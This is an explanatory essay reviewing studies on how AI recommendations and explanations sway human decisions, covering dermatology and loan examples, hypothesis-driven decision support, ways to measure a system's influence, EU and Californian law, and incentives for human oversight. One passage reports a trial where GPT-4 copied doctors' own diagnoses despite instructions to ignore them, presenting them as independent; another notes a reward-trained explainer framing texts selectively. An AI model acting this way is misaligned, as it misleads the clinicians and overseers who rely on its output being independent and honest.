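### Readers who know the subject

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task than the lay people had, asking them to look at photographs of skin conditions, without any patient history, and type up to three diagnoses. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The classifier was right in about 79% of cases, and its prediction alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 percentage points. With a written explanation, the gain was 17.7 points.

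Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians "performed best" with only a prediction. This is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from −20.7 to +4.4 (p = 0.268), so the explanation could have greatly reduced the physicians' accuracy or slightly improved it.

Wrong predictions did not measurably lower the physicians' accuracy, with or without an explanation, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians can resist the AI's mistakes. This may be true, but it is hard to tell because the physicians had very few right answers to begin with. Lay people were right about 70% of the time before they saw a prediction, so wrong predictions could lower their accuracy much further. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has accepted bad advice,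 but her accuracy does not change. The physicians could therefore have accepted wrong advice much more often without any effect on the accuracy figures.

For a fairer comparison, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found a higher share of "deferential" participants among them, meaning people who got cases right only when the AI was right. This measure has the same problem, because a student who can't diagnose the two or three cases that the AI got wrong counts as deferential even if she ignored the AI completely. The problem also makes it less surprising that deferential lay people had been less accurate without help (65.8%) than the others (72.5%).

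When *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, described expertise as a "firewall" in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The lead author, Orson Xu, told MIT News that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the explanation against their training, while lay people may use it to form an opinion. His account of why expertise should help is reasonable, but the experiment did not observe how people used the explanations.

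Other experiments give less reason to rely on expertise. Lane and colleagues found that when GPT-4 rejected an entry, its reasons influenced experts and non-experts about equally. In Khanna and colleagues' study, knowing the answer was not enough to protect students from a wrong explanation. Those who had diagnosed the case correctly lost 14.4 points, while those who had been wrong lost only 1.3, partly because they had almost no points to lose. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists also became more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it explained its classifications.

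Greater confidence does little harm if it goes with greater accuracy. The best result for explanations in Xu and colleagues' study was that physicians' confidence was more closely related to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations. A doctor who is less confident in her wrong diagnoses has a reason to seek a second opinion on them, even if the explanation did not help her find the right one.

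### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also tested whether it matters when people see the AI's answer. In the human-first order, people diagnosed each image on their own, then reconsidered with the AI's output. In the AI-first order, they diagnosed each image with the AI's output visible, then reconsidered with it hidden. People in both orders made two decisions per image, so the effort was roughly the same.

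Seeing the AI first made no measurable difference to final accuracy. The estimated difference was 0.5 points for lay people (p = 0.650) and 2.0 points for physicians (p = 0.572), with a confidence interval for physicians of about −9 to +5. Seeing the AI first did seem to increase the share of deferential participants, by 8.4 points on average among lay people, which was not significant after adjustment for other factors, and by 19.0 points among physicians who read written explanations. The increase among physicians amounts to about four people, since the 153 physicians were spread over eight groups of about 19 each.

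The abstract states that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the suggestion was wrong, and the discussion calls the result "clear evidence" for a human-first order. Neither claim fits well with the finding on final accuracy. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because only people in the human-first order could see the AI's answer when they made their final decision. Hiding the answer may have helped the AI-first group recover from bad advice. The experiment gives some reason to suspect that seeing an answer early pulls people's later judgement towards it (anchoring), but it doesn't show that a human-first order makes final decisions more accurate.

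### Time to read

People under time pressure might accept explanations they would otherwise question. In a study by Lane and colleagues, evaluators judged competition entries with a countdown of two and a half minutes for each. Some received reasons of around 200 words, written by GPT-4, on whether the entry met each of the competition's criteria. These evaluators took no longer to decide than the others, so they must have either skipped some of the reasons or spent less time on the entry itself.

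Everyone in the experiment had the same countdown, so its results can't show how much of the effect came from time pressure. Marusich and colleagues set no time limit and still found more reliance, so explanations can have this effect on people who aren't in a hurry. Their participants also took much longer to decide after reading an extremely persuasive explanation, even though the researchers started timing only once the full text was on the screen, and the extra time did not make them more accurate.

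How people use their time may matter more than how much of it they have. Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks in most of their sessions. When GPT-4 rejected an entry on factual grounds and gave its reasons, evaluators who clicked around the entry more were more likely to overrule the rejection. They may have looked more closely and found that GPT-4 was wrong, or they may have disagreed from the start and looked for support. The recordings can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

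### Whether the reader can check the explanation

MIT Solve's criteria differ in how easily an evaluator can check them. Some are factual, such as whether the applicants have at least built a prototype. Others are matters of opinion, such as whether an entry is good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. The table shows how often evaluators made the decision that GPT-4 recommended.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
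|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on factual criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on matters of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

GPT-4's reasons made evaluators follow it more often only when it rejected an entry on a matter of opinion. This could be because evaluators can check an application for a prototype but have no comparable way to check GPT-4's claim that an entry is weak. However, agreement on matters of opinion also started much lower, so it had more room to rise. The reasons had the most influence where evaluators on their own disagreed with GPT-4 most.

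A statement can also look easier to check than it is. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's explanations rarely mentioned signs that were not in the photograph. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation included the statement that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Anyone can see this in the photograph, but a lay person doesn't know how uneven a harmless mole can be, and so can't use it to judge the diagnosis. Lay people also did not seem to notice when three dermatologists had rated an explanation as low quality. They were about 12 points more accurate with low-rated written explanations than with low-rated heat maps, but only because the predictions in those cases were right.

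Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested what happens when an AI gives correct advice with a wrong explanation. They asked 160 people to sort pictures of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. The AI's advice was always correct, but for one group GPT-4o's explanation described features of another style. These explanations referred to things visible in the picture, so participants could not spot the mistake by glancing at the building, but they could open a description of each style and compare.

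| Help | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice alone | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice with incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

People given incorrect explanations were significantly less accurate than those given correct ones, so the content of the explanations made some difference. The gap between incorrect explanations and advice alone was less than 2 points and could be due to chance. Most people evidently followed the advice regardless of the explanation. Because the advice was always correct, the experiment measures only how often people accept correct advice, and those who rejected it because they noticed the faulty reasoning lost accuracy.

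Spitzer and colleagues also expected incorrect explanations to make people worse at the task once the AI was gone. They report this decline in the abstract, but their preregistered test did not support it. They found a clearer effect on what people believed they had learned. When asked to describe the three styles, people who had read incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the advice. Phi-2's paragraph about the venture loan could mislead people in a similar way. If the high-risk score was right, an officer who believed the paragraph would still make the right decision on that file, but she might think that the applicant's income and age had counted against him.

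Explanations also help in some cases, as in the radiology experiment described with the research on arguments for several sides. In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of default. Explanations improved their decisions when they added to information the lenders already had, although the lenders undervalued the explanations. For example, a loan officer might know that an applicant has just lost her job. If the explanation correctly reports that the score depends mainly on last year's income, the officer can see that the score is out of date. A black-box explanation would be less useful to the officer, because it could mention income even if the score didn't depend on it.

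## Withholding or delaying the recommendation

In the experiments on moles, diagnoses and news headlines, wrong recommendations did much of their harm even when they came without an explanation. A system could therefore withhold its recommendation and give the person only evidence, or show the recommendation only after the person has reached a judgement. Researchers have tried both, and only some of their experiments found that decisions improved.

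### Bluster and Prudence

Miller once asked an audience of more than 100 people to choose between two advisers, Bluster, who makes recommendations, and Prudence, who only offers evidence. Only three people preferred Bluster. Yet most decision support works like Bluster, an approach Miller calls recommendation-driven. He calls Prudence's approach hypothesis-driven decision support, or evaluative AI.

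A doctor who receives a recommendation has to judge both what is wrong with the patient and whether the system's reasoning is sound. An ordinary explanation helps mainly with the second task. If she disagrees with the recommendation, the system has little else to offer her. The explanation may include reasons for choosing one diagnosis over another, but these give her only the case against the alternative, and she may want to know the evidence for it.

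Miller's medical example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions from a close-up image and a few details about the patient. There are seven possible diagnoses. The procedure goes like this:

1. The doctor examines the lesion and starts to think about what could explain it.
2. The tool drops the unlikely diagnoses and leaves three: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer) and actinic keratosis (a patch of sun-damaged skin). It doesn't say which is most likely.
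3. The doctor chooses one to look into, say basal cell carcinoma.
4. The tool lists the evidence for it, which is the lesion's position on the back, its colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding. It also lists the evidence against it, which is the asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour.
5. The doctor does the same for any other diagnosis she has in mind, and can ask how two of them compare.
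6. She makes the diagnosis, using her own knowledge as well as the evidence, and reconsiders if something new turns up.

Miller concedes that these three diagnoses would rarely end up on the same shortlist, and he offers the case only as an illustration.

The evidence against the doctor's own idea is probably the most useful part. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph (2003). Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. Those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

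The tool still gives some advice, because it has ruled out four diagnoses before the doctor asks about any. If the patient has one of those four, the shortlist points the doctor away from it. A shortlist is less likely than a single recommendation to leave out the right diagnosis, but a doctor may also be less inclined to question it.

Miller intends the method for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the person has time to explore. He admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the method will probably take more mental effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, treats the extra effort as acceptable in fields such as medicine and law. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest a version for language models, with guardrails that let a model give arguments about candidate diagnoses but not a final decision.

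### Evidence from which people can work out the answer

To build such a system, someone has to decide how much each piece of evidence counts. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a finding *x*, it is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that applies the same measure to images of skin lesions.

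In the loan file with five findings, the weights for default are 1.10 for the size of the loan, 0.69 for renting and 0.69 for the new business. The ten years with one employer and the clean payment record have weights of −1.39 each. The total is −0.29, slightly against default. If default and repayment were equally likely to begin with, an officer who adds up all five weights has worked out the recommendation that the system withheld. Le and colleagues' decision model can also produce an answer this way, by selecting the hypothesis with the highest total.

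The officer at least has to look at the evidence to find the answer, and she can disagree with part of it. Le and colleagues propose letting people adjust the weights. A doctor who notices that the software has counted the hair around a mole as evidence could set that finding's weight to zero.

### Three tests of hypothesis-driven support

Le and colleagues asked people without special training to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of the house. One group also saw the decision model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw evidence for all three price levels without a prediction. The third group made more accurate decisions than the other two. Compared with the group that saw the prediction, it relied less on wrong predictions but rejected slightly more correct ones.

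Participants' written reasons suggest that they relied more on the evidence and less on their own knowledge of houses when they were given evidence for every price level. This counts slightly against the method, which is meant to make better use of human expertise, although these participants were not experts.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement. Participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 personal characteristics. They received £3 and could earn up to £6 more for accurate estimates. Five groups worked with no help, a recommendation, evidence for and against, both the recommendation and the evidence, or two buttons they could click to see the evidence for and against. The buttons were Kornowicz's version of Miller's proposal, but participants engaged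 little with the evidence behind them.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. Le and colleagues showed people the evidence from the start, while Kornowicz let people decide whether to see it, as Miller recommends, which also let them skip it. Kornowicz's task also had more than three times as many features, so reading the evidence took more work.

A later experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), examined the kinds of mistakes people make. In it, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some themes were impostors, suggested by misleading words. GPT-4 had generated the help in advance and was right 70% of the time. People worked with no AI, a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations, or those tools without a recommendation.

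Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given only the recommendation. According to Benk and Miller, the benefit of the slower approach was a stable standard of evidence.

Benk and Miller measured this standard with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell real themes from false ones from how readily they say yes. If *H* is the share of real themes that a person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes that they accept, and *Z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

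sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5 · [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A person with a higher criterion wants more evidence before saying yes. Compared with people who had no AI, the criterion was 0.19 lower with a recommendation, 0.34 lower with a recommendation and explanation, and 0.21 lower with a recommendation and tools for exploring. With the tools alone it was 0.09 lower, which was not significant. Adding the tools to a recommendation therefore did not stop the criterion from falling.

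The shift that Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias" may have been an improvement. The baseline criterion was 1.16, far above the neutral value of zero, so people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. A person with a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 1.16 would accept 25% of real themes and 5% of false ones. If the criterion fell by 0.34, they would accept 37% and 9%. A doctor screening for cancer might accept the extra false alarms, but a forensic analyst who might accuse the wrong suspect has reason to worry about them.

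The advantage of leaving out the recommendation is also uncertain. The criterion was only 0.10 higher with the exploration tools alone than with a recommendation alone, and each group's comparison with the control group has a standard error of 0.06, so the two designs may not differ in this respect. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task shifted their criterion just as much. But all the participants were lay people, so this is weak evidence about forensic analysts or doctors.

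### Training explanations that omit the answer

A language model can also point to things worth checking without giving its conclusion. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) describes a model trained to do this for people judging whether a short text came from a person or an AI. Every explanation was a list of two to six points, each starting with "Look for" and naming something to check, such as a kind of phrase or a pattern in the sentences.

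The texts were Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT and versions of the same posts rewritten by GPT-5.4. For each text, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 each wrote a candidate explanation, and the researchers kept the two that were least alike. Then 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 texts with these explanations. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing, and only 41.2% of the time when the text came from an AI.

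The training used these decisions indirectly, through a simulator, a small model that predicts how likely readers are to answer "AI" when shown a particular text and explanation. It correctly predicted 71.0% of decisions about texts it had not been trained on. Shu and colleagues estimate that no predictor could exceed 72.9% without knowing who was answering. A version given only the texts reached 60.8%, so the simulator had learned something about the effect of the explanations.

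The researchers then used the simulator to train Qwen 3.6, an open model from Alibaba. For each new text, Qwen wrote eight explanations, and the simulator estimated the probability *q* that a reader of each one would decide correctly. The reward was

r = 1 + log q, with a minimum of −5

An explanation with a *q* of 0.8 scored 0.78, one with 0.5 scored 0.31, and one with 0.1 scored −1.30. The logarithm steeply penalizes explanations that would mislead nearly everyone. Training raised the probability of explanations that scored above the average of their group of eight, with a small penalty for length.

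To test the result, 693 people made 7,455 decisions about texts not used in training. Each person saw explanations from one of four versions of Qwen, which differed in what the training rewarded. The table gives estimates adjusted for differences between people and between texts.

| What the training rewarded | Accuracy, all texts | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by simulated readers, based on real people | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
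| Correct decisions by simulated readers, based on a language model | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Correct answers by the explainer itself | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Explanations that a language model preferred | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

Training on real human decisions clearly made the explanations more useful. It is unclear whether leaving out the answer helped, because no group saw the answer stated and no group worked without an explanation.

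Readers can often guess the answer from a hint's wording. For one AI-written post, a hint about "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests an AI author, while a hint about informal emotive language in the same sentence suggests a person. With the original explanations, people correctly identified 65.3% of AI texts when the hints described typical AI features and 37.3% when the hints described typical human ones. This difference suggests that readers took the hints as a verdict, but it doesn't prove that the hints caused it, because the texts may have differed too.

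The training may even have encouraged this. The reward depended on whether simulated readers reached the right answer, and an explainer can lead them there by choosing features that all point to it. For a post by an unemployed graduate, the trained model listed specific autobiographical details, informal asides, repeated expressions of frustration and awkward grammar, all of which suggest a human author. Such a list frames the text selectively without stating a conclusion. It helps readers when the explainer has classified the text correctly, but it could mislead them when the explainer is wrong. Shu and colleagues do not report how people did in those cases.

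Leaving out the answer can also make decisions less accurate when the system is much better at the task than the person. The version of Qwen that Shu and colleagues rewarded for its own correct answers was correct on 85.7% of test texts. Someone who copied those answers would have scored 22 percentage points higher than people did with the best explanations.

Withholding the recommendation can improve decisions when the system is weaker. In the earlier loan example, officers who read a fluent explanation were right 72% of the time with a system that was 80% accurate, and 60% of the time with one that was 50% accurate. If they could judge 65% of files correctly from the evidence alone, withholding the recommendation would lower their accuracy by 7 points with the better system and raise it by 5 points with the worse one.

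### Leaving the answer implicit

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a version in which people could work out the answer with some effort. They gave 400 people two logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half was wrong.

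One group saw the answer with an explanation. Another saw an implicit answer. For the LSAT questions, this was an argument for one of the options that never named it, and for the jars, it was a calculation with the last step removed. A third group saw the ordinary advice with a reminder to verify it. The table covers cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, advice counts as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's estimate, and any movement towards it counts as acceptance.

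| Task and form of advice | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT, answer stated | 66% | 56% |
| LSAT, answer implicit | 58% | 37% |
| LSAT, answer stated with reminder | 71% | 44% |
| Jars, answer stated | 91% | 85% |
| Jars, answer implicit | 67% | 57% |
| Jars, answer stated with reminder | 91% | 78% |

On the LSAT questions, leaving the answer implicit reduced acceptance of bad advice by 19 points (p = 0.002). Acceptance of good advice fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance. In the jar task, acceptance of bad advice fell by 28 points and acceptance of good advice by 24, and both drops were statistically significant. Many people seem to have ignored the unfinished calculation whether or not it would have helped them.

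If these changes held in other settings, the implicit answer would do more harm than good once the advice was right more than about 70% of the time on questions like the LSAT ones, or 54% on the jars. These rough thresholds apply only when the person and the model disagree at first. Many current models would exceed them on routine questions.

People also spent longer on implicit advice than on advice that stated the answer. In the jar task, the ratio of time spent on the advice to time previously spent on their own estimate was nearly twice as high. Final performance did not differ significantly between the groups in either task.

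The one-sentence reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice accepted (p = 0.04), and it took people hardly any extra time. But the ratio improved significantly only on the LSAT questions, and Bo and colleagues made many comparisons, so one result at this level is weak evidence. They suspect that people would learn to ignore a reminder that appears every time.

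### Making people decide first

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested what they called cognitive forcing functions, features of a system that make people think before they accept its advice. In the three that Le and colleagues describe, people saw the recommendation only when they asked for it, only after they had made their own decision, or only after a 30-second wait.

According to Miller, these measures slightly reduced people's acceptance of wrong recommendations compared with ordinary explanations, but task performance did not differ significantly, and people liked them least. Miller objects that the measures only delay the recommendation, and the system still gives no information about the other options.

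Bo and colleagues' experiment shows that deciding first is not enough to protect people from bad advice. Participants answered alone before seeing GPT-4o's suggestion, but on the LSAT questions they still switched to 56% of the wrong answers that were stated outright. They might have accepted even more without this step, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately. Across the LSAT conditions, participants' confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than when they had made the right choice (p = 0.02).

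A person who decides first can also become attached to that decision. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who gave their own reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to use its advice, even when it was more accurate than they were. Deciding first can make people more resistant to good advice as well as bad, so its value depends on how often the system is right and the person is wrong.

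### A trial with AI before or after the doctor

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they named possible diagnoses, gave evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had written them.

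The AI was GPT-4 with custom instructions. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group gave it the case and saw its analysis before writing their own answers. The 43 doctors in the AI-second group first answered using ordinary resources such as Google or medical reference sites. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could revise after reading its response. In both groups, the AI could compare the doctor's analysis with its own, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis.

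| Condition | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% | not reported separately |
| AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | not applicable |

The abstract reports 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median of 89.5% rounded up, while the doctors' scores are averages. The score for doctors with ordinary resources comes from the AI-second group's answers before they consulted the AI, so their improvement of about 7 points includes any gain from looking at the case again.

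The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. Xu and colleagues' skin experiments also found no measurable effect of order on final accuracy. In the trial, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026), which matter most to a patient. The AI-second group took 92 seconds longer per case after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, but the difference in time was not significant before that exclusion.

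In this trial, a human-first order seems to have had a drawback and no measurable benefit. That is unsurprising when the AI alone scores 12 points more than the doctors alone, because its influence will usually improve their answers. After consulting the AI, doctors in the AI-second group improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. However, Everett and colleagues do not report separately what happened when the AI was wrong. The trial therefore does not show whether answering first made doctors more resistant to wrong advice, which is the main benefit a delay is supposed to bring.

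The trial also found that the doctor's answer can influence the AI. Doctors in the AI-second group pasted in their own answers with the case, and the model sometimes followed them despite instructions to disregard them. The researchers checked 58 cases for overlap between the doctor's initial diagnoses and the AI's list, which was meant to be independent. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared on the list in 48% of the AI-second cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases.

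A doctor who sees her own diagnoses on the AI's list may take them as independent confirmation when the model has partly copied them from her. Software could prevent this by sending the model the case without her diagnoses, storing its analysis, and showing it to her only after she has entered her own answer.

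## Leaving the final decision to a person

In nearly all the experiments described so far, a person made the final decision, and many people still followed wrong advice. Yet banks, hospitals and legislators often treat human sign-off as a safeguard in itself. The protection it provides depends on the system's actual influence as well as the person's formal authority. A loan officer has formal authority if the bank can't decline an application without her signature. The system's actual influence is the share of applications that would have ended differently if she had never seen its output. She can have formal authority over every application even if that output determines nearly all her decisions.

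### Estimating the system's influence

The override rate, the share of recommendations that officers reject, is the easiest figure to collect. A low rate may mean that officers tend to sign whatever the system proposes, or that they would have reached the same answers alone. Two banks could both have an override rate of 3%, one for each reason.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Officers agree with a recommendation they can see | 97% | 97% |
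| Officers agree with a recommendation hidden from them | 95% | 70% |
| Difference | 2 points | 27 points |

To fill in the second row, a bank can compute a recommendation for every file and hide it from the officer for a random sample of files. If the sample isn't random, officers may work unaided mainly on easy files, or on old files from when the applicants were different. With 200 hidden recommendations, an agreement rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is small enough to tell these two banks apart.

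If showing people a system's recommendation on yes-or-no decisions raises their agreement with it, the system changed at least that share of the decisions. The true share is higher if some people react against the recommendation, because their changes cancel out some of the others. In Lane and colleagues' experiment, seeing GPT-4's recommendation raised evaluators' agreement with it from 54% to 73%, so it changed at least 19% of decisions. The evaluators still overrode GPT-4 in 27% of cases, but that rate alone is not good evidence of independence. Without the recommendation they would have disagreed in 46% of cases, so seeing it removed about two-fifths of the disagreement.

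Having each officer answer before getting the model's help gives a more direct measure, since the bank can compare her first answer with her last one. However, an officer who knows that help is coming may put less work into her first answer.

The override rate, like the overall acceptance rate, doesn't show whether officers are rejecting correct or incorrect recommendations. A lender has trouble finding this out later because it never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid.

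### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

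In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a lender to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign. The case is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency that calculated a score for each applicant before a bank decided on the loan. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and explains that human involvement at the bank made no difference. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court took this description from the German court that had referred the case. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it, as the law firm Bristows points out in *Who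 is making the (automated) decisions?*

The Court asked how strongly the bank relied on the score, which moved the focus from formal authority towards actual influence. But refusal "in almost all cases" only shows how often the bank's decisions agreed with the score. A bank would show the same pattern if its staff would have refused the same people without the score, after reading their payment records, as Bank A does.

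In November 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi reports that a draft compromise among the member states omitted the change. The existing text stays in force unless the member states and the European Parliament agree on a new one.

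Another part of the package amended the EU's AI Act and, according to Digital Policy Alert, came into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to December 2, 2027. These duties include Article 14, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, so a lender could provide all of this and still employ officers who accept almost every recommendation.

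Article 86 of the same Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The right applies even if a person makes the final decision, because the article isn't limited to decisions based solely on the system's output. The organisation has to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A bank that has never measured its system's influence would struggle to explain that role. Phi-2's paragraph about the venture loan would not have adequately explained the main elements, because it omitted the size of the loan. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties, so the postponement may not cover it.

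According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, California's SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone from July 1, 2027. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employer can't use the output if the reviewer fails to corroborate it or finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it didn't primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules. The law doesn't define "primarily relies", so a record of decisions made with the output hidden could be useful evidence.

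The loan file with five findings shows a weakness in the duty to corroborate. Three findings supported "high risk", so a reviewer who looked for support would have found it, although the whole file pointed slightly the other way. The word "incomplete" gives a careful reviewer grounds to object, but only if she also looks for evidence against the output. The law is also narrow. A version the governor vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Another new Californian law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, as PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports.

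Since 2016, American federal law has exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must enable the clinician to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, which rules out the mole classifier in Xu and colleagues' study, but a program that reads written cases might. A black-box explanation gives a clinician medical reasons that she can check, but not the basis on which the model reached its recommendation. She also may not check those reasons. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment could see the whole case, but the reasons still drew them towards wrong diagnoses.

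### The cost of checking a system that is rarely wrong

An officer may stop checking because it isn't worth the effort to her. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the system becomes more reliable.

A small example shows why. Suppose that checking a file properly takes effort that an officer values at $5, and that a proper check catches every error. The bank can't see whether she checks, so it pays her a bonus *R* for each file that turns out right. If the system is right with probability *p* and she signs without looking, she earns *p·R* on average. If she checks, she earns *R* − 5. She therefore checks only if

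(1 − p)·R ≥ 5

| Share of recommendations that are correct | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 80% | $25 |
| 95% | $100 |
| 99% | $500 |
| 99.9% | $5,000 |

An officer who checks gets every file right, so the bank pays this bonus on every file. At 99.9%, it would pay $5,000 per file for $5 worth of effort.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that when pay rises linearly with accuracy, the required payment grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the system's accuracy. They also prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids the problem, including a prize for a month without errors. For people who value each extra dollar equally, however, this general result guarantees only that the payment grows at least with the logarithm of 1/(1 − *p*). When a system improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy, the minimum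 payment rises tenfold under linear pay and by half under the general result. Both are lower bounds, so the real cost could be higher.

An employer can give people a reason to check a system's answers by planting errors. It makes the system give a wrong answer in a random share of tasks and pays a bonus to anyone who corrects it. If 5% of a bank officer's files contain a planted error and she receives $100 for each one she catches, checking earns her an average of $5 per file, however reliable the system is. Ordinary test questions with known answers don't have this effect, because a good system gets nearly all of them right and the officer can pass by accepting its answers unchecked. The bank would need files whose correct answer it already knows, such as past errors it has since corrected, and the officer must not be able to recognise them.

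Planting errors might lead officers to reject more of the right recommendations. With a 99% accurate system and 5% planted errors, they would see about six times as many wrong recommendations as the system produces by itself. Yin and colleagues' model rules out this effect because it assumes that effort only corrects errors.

The model also assumes that the employer can't fine people and that they care only about money and effort. A doctor who is afraid of harming a patient may check even without a bonus. Wharton's summary advises leaders that professional norms alone are not enough, but a model that leaves out norms can't show this.

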